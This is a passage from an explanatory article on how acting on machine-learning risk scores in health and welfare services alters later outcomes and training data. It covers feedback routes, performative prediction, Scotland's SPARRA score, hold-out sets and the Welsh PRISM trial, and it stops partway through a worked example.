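# Machine-learning risk scores in public health and social services: how acting on a score changes later outcomes and data

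## How acting on a risk score changes the data it is later trained on

A risk score is a number from a statistical model that ranks people by their estimated chance of a stated outcome, such as an emergency hospital admission, an overdose, a child's placement in foster care or a finding of fraud. Health services use risk scores to choose patients for extra nursing visits or a review of their medicines. Welfare agencies use them to decide which families to visit and which benefit claims to check. Glaberson (2026), a critic of these tools at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, reported in June that the US federal government was funding a push to expand predictive analytics in state child welfare systems.

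When an agency acts on a risk score, it can change what happens to people or what staff record about them. Such a change is a feedback effect if it enters the data used to train or judge later models. Feedback effects are hard to spot because a score that leads to effective help can look inaccurate afterwards, and one that leads only to more recording can look accurate.

### From records to score and back to records

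Suppose a health service wants to prevent emergency admissions. Its analysts take the age, diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier hospital stays of everyone registered with the service at the start of a past year. They then look up whether each person had an emergency admission in the following twelve months. This is the label, the recorded outcome that they train the model to predict. The model is often a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The analysts fit it by choosing the weights that best match the past labels. For a new person with records x, the fitted model estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x), where Y = 1 means that the person has an emergency admission in the next twelve months.

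The next step is to set a cut-off. If the nurses have time for 500 patients, the cut-off is the score that 500 people exceed. Staff often have discretion as well. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a score for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect since August 2016, and the county says on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page that they use it alongside their experience and clinical expertise.

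Over the year, the nurses make their visits and the service records new admissions and prescriptions. Analysts later retrain the model, meaning they fit it again on these newer data. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) describes a resulting loop in hospitals that retrain at regular intervals, such as every month, in which biased predictions lead to biased discharge decisions, which produce biased training data for the next update.

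A risk score's label may be misleading even before anyone acts on the score, because it is whatever the institution happened to record. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that institutions collect most of their data for administration, and in health care largely for billing. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that a widely used US care-management score used health-care spending as its label. Because less money is spent on Black patients' care, the score was biased against them. They found that removing this bias would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

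### Treated and untreated risk

A patient's untreated risk is her chance of an emergency admission if nobody acts on her score, and her treated risk is her chance if somebody does. Statisticians write Y(0) for the outcome without the action and Y(1) for the outcome with it, so for a patient with characteristics x, the two risks are P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) and P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x). For example, her untreated risk might be 40% and her treated risk 20%.

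If a nurse visits a patient who then stays out of hospital, nobody can find out whether the patient would have stayed out without the visit. The records show the patient's outcome with a visit or without one, but not both, a limit that statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Any estimate of the patient's risk under the option the nurse didn't take has to be based on data from other people.

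A model fitted to everybody's records usually estimates neither risk. It estimates a blend:

recorded risk = (1 − q) × untreated risk + q × treated risk

Here q is the share of similar people who got help, and the formula assumes that they did not differ beforehand from those who didn't get it. The recorded risk for patients like this one is 40% if nobody got help, 30% if half did, and 20% if all did, even though the patients are equally frail in all three cases. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this blend of risks with and without help the risk "under current care".

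Researchers built a model to predict deaths among patients in hospital with pneumonia, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. The model gave low risks to people with asthma because hospitals had been treating them intensively and the treatment had worked. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that made their risk look low. QRISK3, a score that British family doctors use when considering statins, has a milder version of this problem. A person may get a low score because similar people started treatment during the years of follow-up.

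So ordinary care distorts the labels even before anyone introduces a score. The score then links help to the prediction. Once staff send help to the people ranked highest, q is largest for the people the agency most wants to find, and their recorded risk falls furthest below their untreated risk.

Training only on people who went without help does not fix the problem when they differ from the people who got help. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with PREDICT, a cardiovascular model built on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but this does not mean that stopping the medication would lower her risk. The prediction probably drops because doctors prescribe the drugs to people with a history of high blood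 pressure, which the model does not include. A model fitted only to people off the drugs would also give roughly 8%.

Liu and colleagues give two conditions for estimating untreated risk from records. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, some must have gone without help. Whether a person got help must also not depend on anything missing from the records that bears on the outcome. A strict cut-off breaks the first condition, since everyone above it gets help. If caseworkers can use discretion, some people above the cut-off go without help, but this tends to break the second condition, because a caseworker may respond to something unrecorded, such as a parent's manner on the day.

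### Five routes of feedback

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback by the part of the process that a decision alters: who turns up in the data, what the person is like, what the records say about the person, the outcome, or which cases enter the training set. They add a condition that is easy to forget. An effect on outcomes becomes a loop only if someone reuses those outcomes to train or check a model. In health and social services the loop can close in at least five ways:

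- The action prevents the outcome. A nurse's visits keep a high-scoring patient out of hospital, and the new records show a patient with no admission.
- The agency's own decision is the label. A high score tips a caseworker towards investigating a family, the investigation ends in foster care, and the placement counts as a correct prediction.
- Outcomes come to light only where the agency looks. Inspectors check the high-scoring benefit claims, find errors in some, and never learn how many errors the other claims contain.
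- Each contact leaves records that raise later scores. A parent accepts counselling after one hotline call, and the counselling record adds points when the next call comes in.
- People avoid services to avoid being scored. A pregnant woman who fears a high score skips her antenatal appointments, and the agency's data on her thin out.

A prediction is self-defeating when it triggers an action that makes the predicted outcome less likely. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a score for emergency admissions, where a certain drug raises the risk. Doctors see the score and take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. An analyst who then fits a new model to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger. If doctors trusted the new score, they could start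 prescribing the drug again. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling if the action it triggers does harm. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a model that predicts death in hospital. A high score leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

When the label is an agency decision, acting on a risk score can make its prediction come true. Allegheny County describes its score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, says the tool instead estimates the chance of removal to foster care within two years, and so predicts "future agency actions". The auditors argue that the tool also informs those removals. The strength of this feedback depends on how much a score at the hotline influences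 the people who decide on removal months later. If it had no influence, the label would still measure agency behaviour, but there would be no feedback.

A risk score can also be self-fulfilling when it guides where an agency looks, because it changes which outcomes are recorded, though it may not change the outcomes themselves. The underlying data problem is called selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the people an agency chose to investigate or treat. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives two standard cases. Courts can observe re-arrest before trial only among defendants they released on bail. Child-protection agencies observe some outcomes, such as foster-care placement, only in reports they accepted for investigation. If an analyst drops the people with no label, the model describes only the kind of person the agency already picks. Entering them as "no harm found" instead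 treats missing information as evidence of safety.

As records accumulate, they change the inputs to the model. The ACLU auditors found people in Allegheny's data who matched on every characteristic in the model except one, a flag for whether the alleged perpetrator had any history with public behavioural-health services. Those with the flag scored up to three points higher on a scale of 1 to 20. Other flags, which never expire, mark whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. This is good evidence that a record can raise a score, but it does not establish that an earlier score produced the record. When Allegheny County planned a separate score for families with newborns, Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling*, advised it to monitor how scoring and targeting affected the volume of data it captured on those families.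 An extra record on its own raises the prediction but not the outcome. The prediction becomes self-fulfilling when the higher score leads to more investigation and the investigation produces the label.

Avoidance is the least documented response to risk scores, though there is much better evidence that people avoid the agencies that use the scores. *Understanding Barriers to Disclosure of and Treatment for Substance Use During Pregnancy* (Ranasingha, Oni and Islam, 2026) reviewed 19 studies, most of which found fear of child protective services among the barriers. *Healthcare experiences of pregnant and postnatal women and healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, quotes an American woman who stayed away from prenatal care "because of my name being on that list". Some parents cannot easily avoid these agencies. *It’s two separate systems that … keep you under a thumb*, a study of people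 with child-support and criminal-court debts, cites research on mothers who stay in contact with child protection but hide hardships that might provoke a response.

The direction of this last kind of feedback depends on who records the outcome. A woman who misses antenatal care may have a worse birth, which the hospital will record, making the prediction self-fulfilling. But if the model is trained on an outcome that only the avoided service would detect, her absence lowers her recorded risk while her actual risk rises.

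### Two groups that trade places

A small example shows how prevention affects a retrained model. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each. Untreated risk is 40% in A and 25% in B. Help halves a person's risk, but an agency can help only one group a year. Each year it retrains the model on the previous year's records and helps the group with the higher score.

The first model comes from data with no help in them, so it puts A on top.

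| | Bad outcomes in A | Bad outcomes in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, help goes to A | 200 (20%) | 250 (25%) | 450 |
| Year 2, help goes to B | 400 (40%) | 125 (12.5%) | 525 |

After year 1, the recorded rate of bad outcomes is 20% for A and 25% for B, so help goes to B once the model is retrained. After year 2, the rates are 40% for A and 12.5% for B, so help returns to A after the next retraining. Over the two years there are 975 bad outcomes. There would have been 900 if A had been helped both times, and 1,300 with no help at all.

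Each model fits its training data exactly but then predicts badly for group A. The first predicts 40% and the agency sees 20%, while the second predicts 20% and the agency sees 40%. An evaluator who compared the programme with no programme would count 325 bad outcomes avoided and correctly call it a success, but would miss the 75 avoidable ones that still occurred. Liley and colleagues prove that, with repeated retraining, predictions can settle into alternating between two values, as they do here, or converge on one, depending on how strongly help responds to the score.

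Keeping older data slows the swing but does not stop it. Suppose the analysts keep one year of data from before the score and add each new year to it. While A gets the help, its pooled rate falls from 40% to 30%, then 26.7%, then 25%, the same as B's. After one more year of help, A's rate falls to 24% and B ranks highest. Adding a column for who got help does not fix the model after year 1 either, because everyone in A got it. A hold-out set, a group of people for whom the agency deliberately makes decisions without the score, is meant to address this problem.

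The example assumes that help halves everybody's risk. This makes A the right group to help, because helping it prevents 200 outcomes rather than 125. In real programmes, the people at highest risk may not be the ones who gain most. Liu and colleagues discuss a US scheme that sent unemployed people to compulsory job services according to how long a model predicted they would stay on benefits. The predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. An agency in that position could estimate untreated risk perfectly and still help the wrong people.

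### Equal harm, unequal records

Suppose two groups of 1,000 have the same true rate of harm, 10%, but the agency investigates only one of them. In that group, 90% of the harm is recorded, so the records show 90 cases, or 9%. In the other group, only 50% is recorded, through doctors, schools or neighbours, so the records show 50 cases, or 5%.

A model trained on these records rates the investigated group as nearly twice as risky as the other. The agency therefore investigates the same group again, and the next year's records are the same. In the example of groups A and B, help lowered the recorded risk of whichever group received it, so the riskier rating moved from one group to the other. Investigation has no such correcting effect here. The records would rate the neglected group as riskier only if its true rate of harm rose above 18%.

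In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) found that a small difference between two areas can grow until police go to only one of them. In their mathematical model, one officer covers both areas, and a random draw weighted by past recorded incidents decides where the officer goes each day. If the true crime rates are 10% and 11% and the officer is the only source of data, the officer eventually goes to the 11% area every time. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and the starting counts. Reports from residents weaken the effect but do not remove it. The model is deliberately simple and concerns policing, whereas a child-protection agency usually has more outside reports than the officer does, which the 50% represents.

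A programme can also both prevent harm and record more of it, and the two effects can hide each other in the data. Suppose the investigations in the example cut true harm in the investigated group from 10% to 6%. If 90% of that harm is recorded, recorded harm would be 5.4%, against 5% in the group that nobody investigated. The programme would have prevented two-fifths of the harm in the investigated group, yet that group would look slightly riskier in its data.

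### Feedback and ordinary drift

Scores also go out of date for reasons unrelated to their use, such as when a new drug arrives or a recession pushes more families into debt. Statisticians call this drift. Fybish and Susnjak separate changes that start outside the model, such as population ageing, from changes that result from using it. A change is of the first kind if it would have happened even if nobody had acted on the score.

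An agency may be unable to tell whether outcomes improved because it acted on a score or because something else changed. For example, a model might predict that 40% of a group will go into hospital, when only 20% do. Nurses' visits may have prevented the other admissions, or a new medicine may have reached everyone that year. If the medicine was responsible, the analysts should retrain the model on the latest data, which best reflect current risk. Otherwise it would produce what Liu and colleagues, borrowing a term from Koepke and Robinson, call "zombie predictions", which overestimate risk because they ignore changes since the old data were collected. But if the visits lowered admissions, the latest data understate the risk patients would face without them. Retraining on those data would lower the patients' scores and take the nurses away from the people they are keeping out of hospital.

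## Scotland's emergency-admission score and the effect of retraining

Since 2006, Scotland's health service has scored patients for their risk of emergency admission using SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission). The researchers who built the newest version of the score encountered the retraining problem in practice. Public Health Scotland recalculates the score every month and makes it available to general practitioners (GPs). About 395,000 Scottish residents, or one in 14, had at least one emergency admission in the year to March 2022.

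### What SPARRA predicts and who sees it

A SPARRA score, from 1 to 99, estimates a person's percentage chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) report in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* that about 80% of the population has a score. *What is SPARRA?*, a Right Decisions guidance page for NHS Scotland staff, puts the number at about 4.2 million patients. Most people without a score have had no recorded contact with the health service.

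The inputs include age, sex, the deprivation level of the person's area, earlier hospital stays, long-term conditions and prescriptions. They do not include GPs' consultation records, because Scotland does not collect these centrally. If a GP responds to a high score with a phone call or a longer appointment, the national data will usually contain no record of it, so analysts cannot tell who got help.

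Any GP in Scotland can see the scores after getting information-governance approval. The scores are meant to help GPs plan care for patients before a crisis, but GPs do not have to act on them. GPs once had incentives to review patients who scored between 40 and 60, in the hope of finding high-risk patients they had not already identified.

Version 3 of the score came into use in 2012. It consists of four logistic regressions, one each for people over 75, people aged 16 to 75 with a history of health-service contact, people aged 16 to 55 who had recently been to an accident and emergency department, and children under 16. Someone who belongs to more than one group gets the highest of their scores. The developers never retrained version 3. Earlier versions had covered less than 30% of the population, so the data used to train version 3 were largely unaffected by earlier scores.

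### Version 4 and the data it came from

Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe version 4 in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. They trained it on the records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018. It combines several machine-learning models, mainly ones built from decision trees, and also uses clusters of diagnoses and prescriptions that tend to occur together. The label now includes deaths as well as emergency admissions, because otherwise a person who died at home in the follow-up year would count as a good outcome.

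Version 4 is only slightly more accurate than version 3 on the usual measure. If one person who had an emergency admission or died and one who did neither are picked at random, version 4 gives the first the higher score 79.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for version 3. But among the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, version 4's group included about 4,000 more who had an emergency admission or died. Assuming that a fifth of admissions are avoidable, the researchers estimated that GPs using version 4 would have to help about 1,500 fewer patients to prevent 3,000 admissions.

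All of these comparisons use outcomes from years when GPs could already see version 3. Suppose version 3 gave a patient a score of 60, her GP stepped in, and she stayed out of hospital. Version 3 would then seem to have overestimated her risk, while version 4, which was trained on data from patients like her, would seem accurate. Some of version 4's advantage could therefore come from learning the effects of GPs acting on version 3. The researchers acknowledge that version 4 estimates a patient's risk after GPs have acted on version 3, and that some patients could lose help if version 4 replaced version 3.

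Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and it may be modest. Thoma and colleagues found version 3 generally well calibrated in data from May 2016, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the people with a score of 30 went on to have the outcome. If GPs had been preventing a large share of admissions among high scorers, the recorded rates should have fallen below the scores. This evidence is weak, though, because rising admissions for other reasons could have hidden a preventive effect, and the check counted deaths, which version 3 was not built to predict.

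As a safeguard, the researchers propose giving GPs the higher of the two scores. If version 3 rated a patient at 40 and version 4 rates her at 24, her GP would see 40. They found that this slightly reduces accuracy, but they accept this to avoid underestimating anyone's risk because of earlier help. But GPs would also get the higher score when a patient's risk has truly fallen, so some patients would get the "zombie predictions" described earlier, from a model fitted more than a decade ago.

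It is unclear whether version 4 is in use. Thoma and colleagues expected a national launch by the end of 2024. In April 2026, *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, a Vallejos Group web page by some of version 4's developers, still described the launch as coming soon. It said version 4 would replace version 3 and did not mention the higher-of-two rule. Public Health Scotland's *Health intelligence and data management* page lists SPARRA among the agency's tools without giving a version number.

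The plan is to recalculate scores monthly with version 4 but not to retrain it regularly. To test whether a fixed model would stay accurate, the researchers trained one on data up to May 2014 and used it to make predictions at five later dates, up to May 2017. Its accuracy did not decline, which is reassuring about ordinary drift over three years. Scotland therefore faces the effects of a single replacement after a long interval, while a service that retrains every month or year faces a longer chain of effects from successive replacements.

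### Why a retrained score comes out too low

Three years before the version 4 paper, several of the same researchers worked out the mathematics of such a chain. In that 2021 paper, Liley and colleagues divide time into periods. Doctors act on one model's scores throughout each period, and analysts fit the next period's model when it ends.

As in the earlier example of the risky drug, the analysts pair patients' characteristics from before the doctor acted with outcomes from afterwards, so the new model underestimates the risk patients would face without treatment. The doctor may change something that is recorded in the data, such as a prescription, or something that isn't, such as blood pressure in another of the paper's examples.

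A small calculation shows what happens when the cycle repeats. Take patients with an untreated risk of 0.40, and suppose that doctors give help in proportion to the score, so that a score of 0.40 leads to help that removes 40% of the risk. Each period's recorded risk becomes the next period's score:

new score = 0.40 × (1 − old score)

| Period | Score doctors see | Share of risk removed | Recorded risk |
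|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 40.0% | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 24.0% | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.304 | 30.4% | 0.278 |
| 4 | 0.278 | 27.8% | 0.289 |

The scores converge to 0.286, the only value that retraining leaves unchanged, since 0.40 × (1 − 0.286) = 0.286. An evaluator would then find no error, because the model predicts that 28.6% of these patients will have an admission and 28.6% of them do. But the prediction stays accurate only while doctors keep responding to it. If a manager decided that patients at 28.6% no longer needed extra care, their risk would return to 40%.

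The largest error comes at the first replacement, when the score drops from 0.40 to 0.24. For a service like Scotland's, which replaces its model about once a decade, that drop matters far more than where the scores would eventually settle.

Doctors also differ in how they use a score. If half respond as above and half ignore it, the score settles at 0.333. Patients of the responsive doctors then have a risk of 0.267, and patients of the others still have a risk of 0.40. The score is correct on average, but it is too high for the first group and too low for the second, who are getting no extra help.

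### When scores settle and when they swing

Whether the score stabilizes under repeated retraining depends on how much the recorded risk changes when the score changes. In the calculation above, raising the score by 0.10 lowers the recorded risk by 0.04, so each retraining produces an error 0.4 times the size of the previous one, and the errors shrink toward zero.

Now suppose that doctors do nothing for patients who score below 0.20, remove three-quarters of the risk for those above 0.35, and increase their help steadily in between. A score of 0.40 brings the recorded risk down to 0.10, which becomes the new score after retraining. At 0.10 nobody gets help, so the recorded risk returns to 0.40, and the score keeps alternating between the two values. A score of about 0.267 would reproduce itself, but retraining moves nearby scores away from it. Between 0.20 and 0.35, each rise of 0.10 in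 the score lowers the recorded risk by 0.20, so the score's distance from 0.267 doubles with each retraining. Starting from 0.27, the scores run 0.26, 0.28, 0.24, 0.32, 0.16, 0.40, 0.10, and then continue to alternate between 0.40 and 0.10.

Liley and colleagues prove the general result, writing h for the function that turns the old score into the new one and z₀ for the score that h leaves unchanged. Because higher scores bring more help, h slopes downwards, and there is exactly one z₀. If the slope at z₀ is −1 or steeper, scores that start anywhere else end up alternating between two values. Scores are certain to settle if the product of two sensitivities is small enough: how much patients' characteristics change when the score changes, and how much risk changes when those characteristics change. Scores are most likely to swing when help is very effective and the cut-off is sharp, as in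 the two-group example earlier, where all the help went to whichever group ranked higher.

The proof assumes that the underlying risks stay the same from period to period, that analysts use only the latest period's data and estimate its risks perfectly, and that the effects of help wear off before the next period begins. Real services depart from all of these assumptions to some degree. But noisy data and poor statistics do not cause the swings in the model, so a larger data set or a better algorithm would not remove them.

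A better type of model could even appear less accurate than the one it replaces. Liley and colleagues simulated a service that replaces a crude model, which sorts patients into only two risk levels, with a logistic regression. Without interventions, the switch would reduce the average error from 0.124 to 0.056. When doctors act on the crude model's scores, the logistic regression's error is 0.197. Managers who compared 0.124 with 0.197 could conclude that the new type of model was worse and return to the crude one, even though the interventions caused the increase.

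Simple retraining remains appropriate where nobody acts on the predictions. For example, surgeons can use EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, only to inform patients. If the score does not affect who has surgery or how doctors care for patients, it does not affect the data used for retraining.

### Adding a new score to the old one

In the preprint of their 2021 paper, Liley and colleagues propose an alternative called successive adjuvancy, which they left out of the published version for length. Doctors keep the old score and act on it as before, then act again on the new score, which estimates the risk that remains. A third model would estimate the risk remaining after both rounds of help, and so on.

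The second model's score is correct if doctors look at it after acting on the first model's score. In the first calculation, the second model's score of 0.24 describes patients who have already had help in response to a score of 0.40, so doctors who use it in place of the first score will be misled. If they give that help first, a further round of help in proportion to the 0.24 brings the risk down to 0.18, and another brings it to 0.15.

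The difficulty is the cost, because each new model adds a round of help and none is ever withdrawn. Liley and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which patients have one changeable characteristic and doctors leave it alone at only one level of risk. They show that if risks and doctors' responses change gradually enough, everybody's risk moves towards that level. With some other responses, the scores become chaotic. Even when risks do converge, equal risk is a strange goal for a health service. Bringing a frail 85-year-old to the same risk as a healthy 30-year-old could use up any budget, and the same money might prevent more admissions elsewhere.

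Successive adjuvancy, in which GPs work through a series of scores in order, is also impractical, as the version 4 paper acknowledges. The paper instead proposes showing the higher of two scores. This preserves the help that patients were getting because of version 3, but the number shown no longer has an exact interpretation, because a GP seeing one number cannot tell which of two different risks it describes.

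### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues set out a general theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020). It covers any model whose use changes the data, whether the predictions defeat or fulfil themselves. A model is represented by its parameters, θ, such as the weights in a logistic regression. Standard machine-learning theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that arises once model θ is in use. The "performative risk" of a model, which Fybish and Susnjak set out in their review, is its average error on the data that it brings about:

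PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In this formula, z is one person's record, including the outcome; ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a penalty for predicting that outcome badly; and E is the average. θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the people they are about.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data its own use produces. The score of 0.286 is stable. With squared error as the loss, the optimal score in the same example is 0.333, which is higher than the recorded risk of 0.267 that results from using it. Overestimating the risk prompts a little more help, which makes admissions rarer and therefore easier to predict. This lowers the average squared error only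 slightly, from 0.204 to 0.200.

Neither property has much to do with patients' health. In this example, giving every patient a score of 1 would bring the maximum help and prevent every admission. It would also produce the worst possible squared error, because the model would have predicted an admission for everybody and nobody would have had one. The conflict is more dangerous when a prediction is self-fulfilling, because a model like the earlier one for deaths in hospital can contribute to the deaths it predicts and have no error.

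Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

ε (epsilon), the sensitivity of the data to the model, is an upper limit on how far the distribution of records can move when the parameters move by one unit. γ (gamma) measures how steeply the loss on a given set of data curves upwards around its lowest point, and so how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. β (beta) is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the records or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so repeated retraining shrinks the distance towards zero if εβ/γ is below 1. For squared error, γ and β are equal, and ε is 0.4 in the first calculation, so the factor is 0.4, as before.

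The condition assumes that people respond gradually to changes in the model. A strict cut-off can violate this, since a tiny change in the model may start or stop help for a large group of similar patients. The condition also assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use, but a patient who stopped smoking under last year's model is still healthier under this year's. The loss must also have a single, well-defined lowest point as the parameters vary, which is true of some logistic regressions but not of the decision-tree methods in SPARRA version 4. A system that fails the condition may still settle, but it is not guaranteed to.

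A stable model can also direct help to the wrong people. Suppose there are 1,000 patients of type X, whose untreated risk is 0.40 and who respond to help as in the first calculation, and 1,000 of type Y, whose untreated risk is 0.30 and for whom help does nothing. With retraining, the predicted risk settles at 0.286 for X and stays at 0.30 for Y, so Y ranks higher and gets slightly more help than X. The two groups have 586 admissions in total. If all the help went to X instead, there would be 466. Further retraining would not reveal the problem, because the model already fits its data perfectly.

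Liley and colleagues see a practical advantage in stability because people are more likely to trust a score that doesn't change with every update. That trust would be misplaced for types X and Y.

### Hold-out sets

The most direct way to learn the untreated risk is to use a hold-out set. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this would work in health care. Doctors would get no scores for the held-out patients, but would use their own judgement and could offer them the same treatments as other patients. Analysts would then retrain the model on only the held-out patients' data. In the first calculation, those patients would still have a risk of 0.40.

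Analysts could also recover the untreated risk by recording everything doctors do because of a score and modelling its effects. Chislett and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most of the UK's health system, where the records are too poor and doctors often could not say how far a score had influenced a decision. SPARRA, for example, has no national data on GP consultations. Another option is to prescribe exactly what doctors must do at each score, so that analysts know what happened. Liley and colleagues note that this could bring the whole procedure under medical-device regulation.

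Comparing outcomes in a randomly chosen hold-out set with those in the rest of the population also shows whether the score improves outcomes, and amounts to a clinical trial of the score. According to the version 4 paper, evaluating SPARRA's real-world effectiveness is complex and has yet to be done.

Each patient added to the holdout set misses whatever benefit the score brings, but makes the next model slightly better for everyone else. *Optimal sizing of a holdout set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) adds up the expected losses for patients inside and outside the set and shows that, under fairly general conditions, a single holdout size minimises the total.

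Some invented numbers show how the trade-off works. Suppose that a perfect model would prevent 5 admissions for every 1,000 people scored, that a model trained on 10,000 held-out patients loses a tenth of this benefit, and that the loss halves each time the hold-out set doubles. For a health board with 100,000 patients, the admissions that a perfect score for everybody would have prevented, but that still happen, are:

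| Size of hold-out set | Among held-out patients | Among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25 | 95 | 120 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 20 | 120 |

The best size for the hold-out set is 10,000 patients, or 10%. On these assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so large services can hold out a much smaller share of their patients than small ones. A national score for 4.2 million people would need a hold-out set of about 65,000, or 1.5%. Predicting a rarer outcome, such as suicide, would take a larger set because each patient's record provides less information.

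Scores can also affect the care of patients in the hold-out set. A GP who has seen scores for most of her patients may learn which combinations of age and prescriptions go with a high score, and treat held-out patients accordingly. Holding out whole practices or areas reduces this problem, but a handful of areas may not be representative of the country. Held-out patients who had a score last year may also still be benefiting from the help they received then. The service could keep the same people in the hold-out set for years, which gives cleaner data but puts the whole burden of going without scores on them, or it could rotate people through the set and accept some contamination.

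### Objections to holding patients out

Doctors have a duty to act in the interests of the patient in front of them, so they ought to consider a useful score. Chislett and colleagues accept that random hold-out sets may breach this duty towards individuals, but argue that going without one also harms patients. Without a hold-out set, each update makes the scores less accurate for everyone, and people whose risk they underestimate may miss care they need. A regulator responsible for the whole population should therefore prefer the hold-out set.

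This reply works better for some scores than for others. A patient whose GP doesn't see her SPARRA score still has a GP who knows her history, but a patient could die for lack of a hospital alarm that warns of sepsis within hours. Chislett and colleagues themselves say that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable where being held out could cause direct harm, even if the patients volunteer.

Consent is the harder problem with a hold-out set. UK law does not necessarily require a patient's consent to train a model on her records, and a doctor does not need consent to consult a model. But a hold-out set withholds a potentially useful score from some patients for the benefit of others, and Chislett and colleagues think that this may ethically call for informed consent. Studies of the UK Biobank's volunteers have found that people who volunteer for research differ from those who don't. Limiting the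 hold-out set to volunteers would therefore respect individual choice but make the model less accurate for the groups who stayed away, and the hold-out set was justified by the accuracy it would provide.

Selecting individuals at random is fairer because it doesn't burden one group more than another. Selecting whole areas means that a patient's address determines whether her doctor has the score, but it lets each doctor treat all patients alike.

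The strength of these objections depends on how much the score helps patients, and nobody has shown that SPARRA helps them. If doctors and researchers are unsure whether it does, a held-out patient gives up no established benefit. She may even be better off, as patients without scores were in a Welsh trial of a similar tool, where introducing the score increased hospital use.

One compromise would be to hold out patients at random but tell the doctor whenever a score is dangerously high. This would protect the patients at highest risk, but it would also remove them from the hold-out set, leaving analysts without data on untreated risk for the people the score is meant to find.

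## The Welsh trial in which a risk score raised hospital use

Researchers in Wales ran a randomised trial of PRISM (Predictive Risk Stratification Model), a score for emergency admissions that was meant to help GPs keep patients out of hospital. Nobody has yet run such a trial of SPARRA. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reported that PRISM increased emergency admissions and other hospital use, though the evidence for the increase is weaker than the published conclusion suggests. If the increase is real, a score of this type can be self-fulfilling.

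### A score tied to a payment

Like SPARRA, PRISM predicts emergency admissions over the next twelve months. Its developers used the records of 300,000 people in Wales to choose 37 variables, covering hospital stays, outpatient visits, GP care and the deprivation of the patient's area. Practice staff saw the scores, updated monthly, on a secure website. The software divided each practice's patients into four risk groups: the highest-scoring 0.5%, the next 4.5%, the next 15% and everyone else. The trial's protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model* (Hutchings, Evans and colleagues, 2013), proposed a different service for each group, from individual case management for the highest to general health promotion for the lowest.

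In the same year, the Welsh government added a payment for similar work to the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which pays GPs for meeting targets. To earn it, a practice had to list the 5% of its patients at highest risk, write care plans for at least a tenth of them, and meet four times a year to review their care. Practices in the trial got the payments throughout but did not have to identify or review anyone until they had PRISM, so the score and the reviews started together.

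Most practices used PRISM for little else. Across all 32 practices, 58 staff registered and logged in 260 times, about eight times per practice, often just to print a list. Evans, Dale and colleagues interviewed GPs and practice managers at 18 of the practices for *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* (2021). Most had applied PRISM to fewer than 0.5% of their patients over a few weeks. They described small changes in care, such as an extra home visit, a new prescription or a pack of emergency drugs for the weekend. Only two practices kept using PRISM after submitting their QOF reports.

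### Random start dates

The trial, called PRISMATIC, had a stepped-wedge design, in which sites start using a tool at randomly ordered dates until all of them have it. The researchers invited all 77 practices in one south Wales health board, and 32 volunteered. They grouped the 32 practices into 11 clusters and randomized the starting order, except that the practices of two GPs who promoted the tool, PRISM, went first. The data run from February 2013 to September 2014. Thirteen practices had PRISM in mid-August 2013, and all 32 had it by mid-May 2014.

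An invented example shows why the staggered dates matter. Suppose every 1,000 patients have 40 emergency admissions in autumn, 50 in winter and 45 in spring, and using the score adds 2 more each season. Cluster A starts using it in winter and cluster B in spring.

| | Autumn | Winter | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 40 | 52 | 47 |
| Cluster B | 40 | 50 | 47 |

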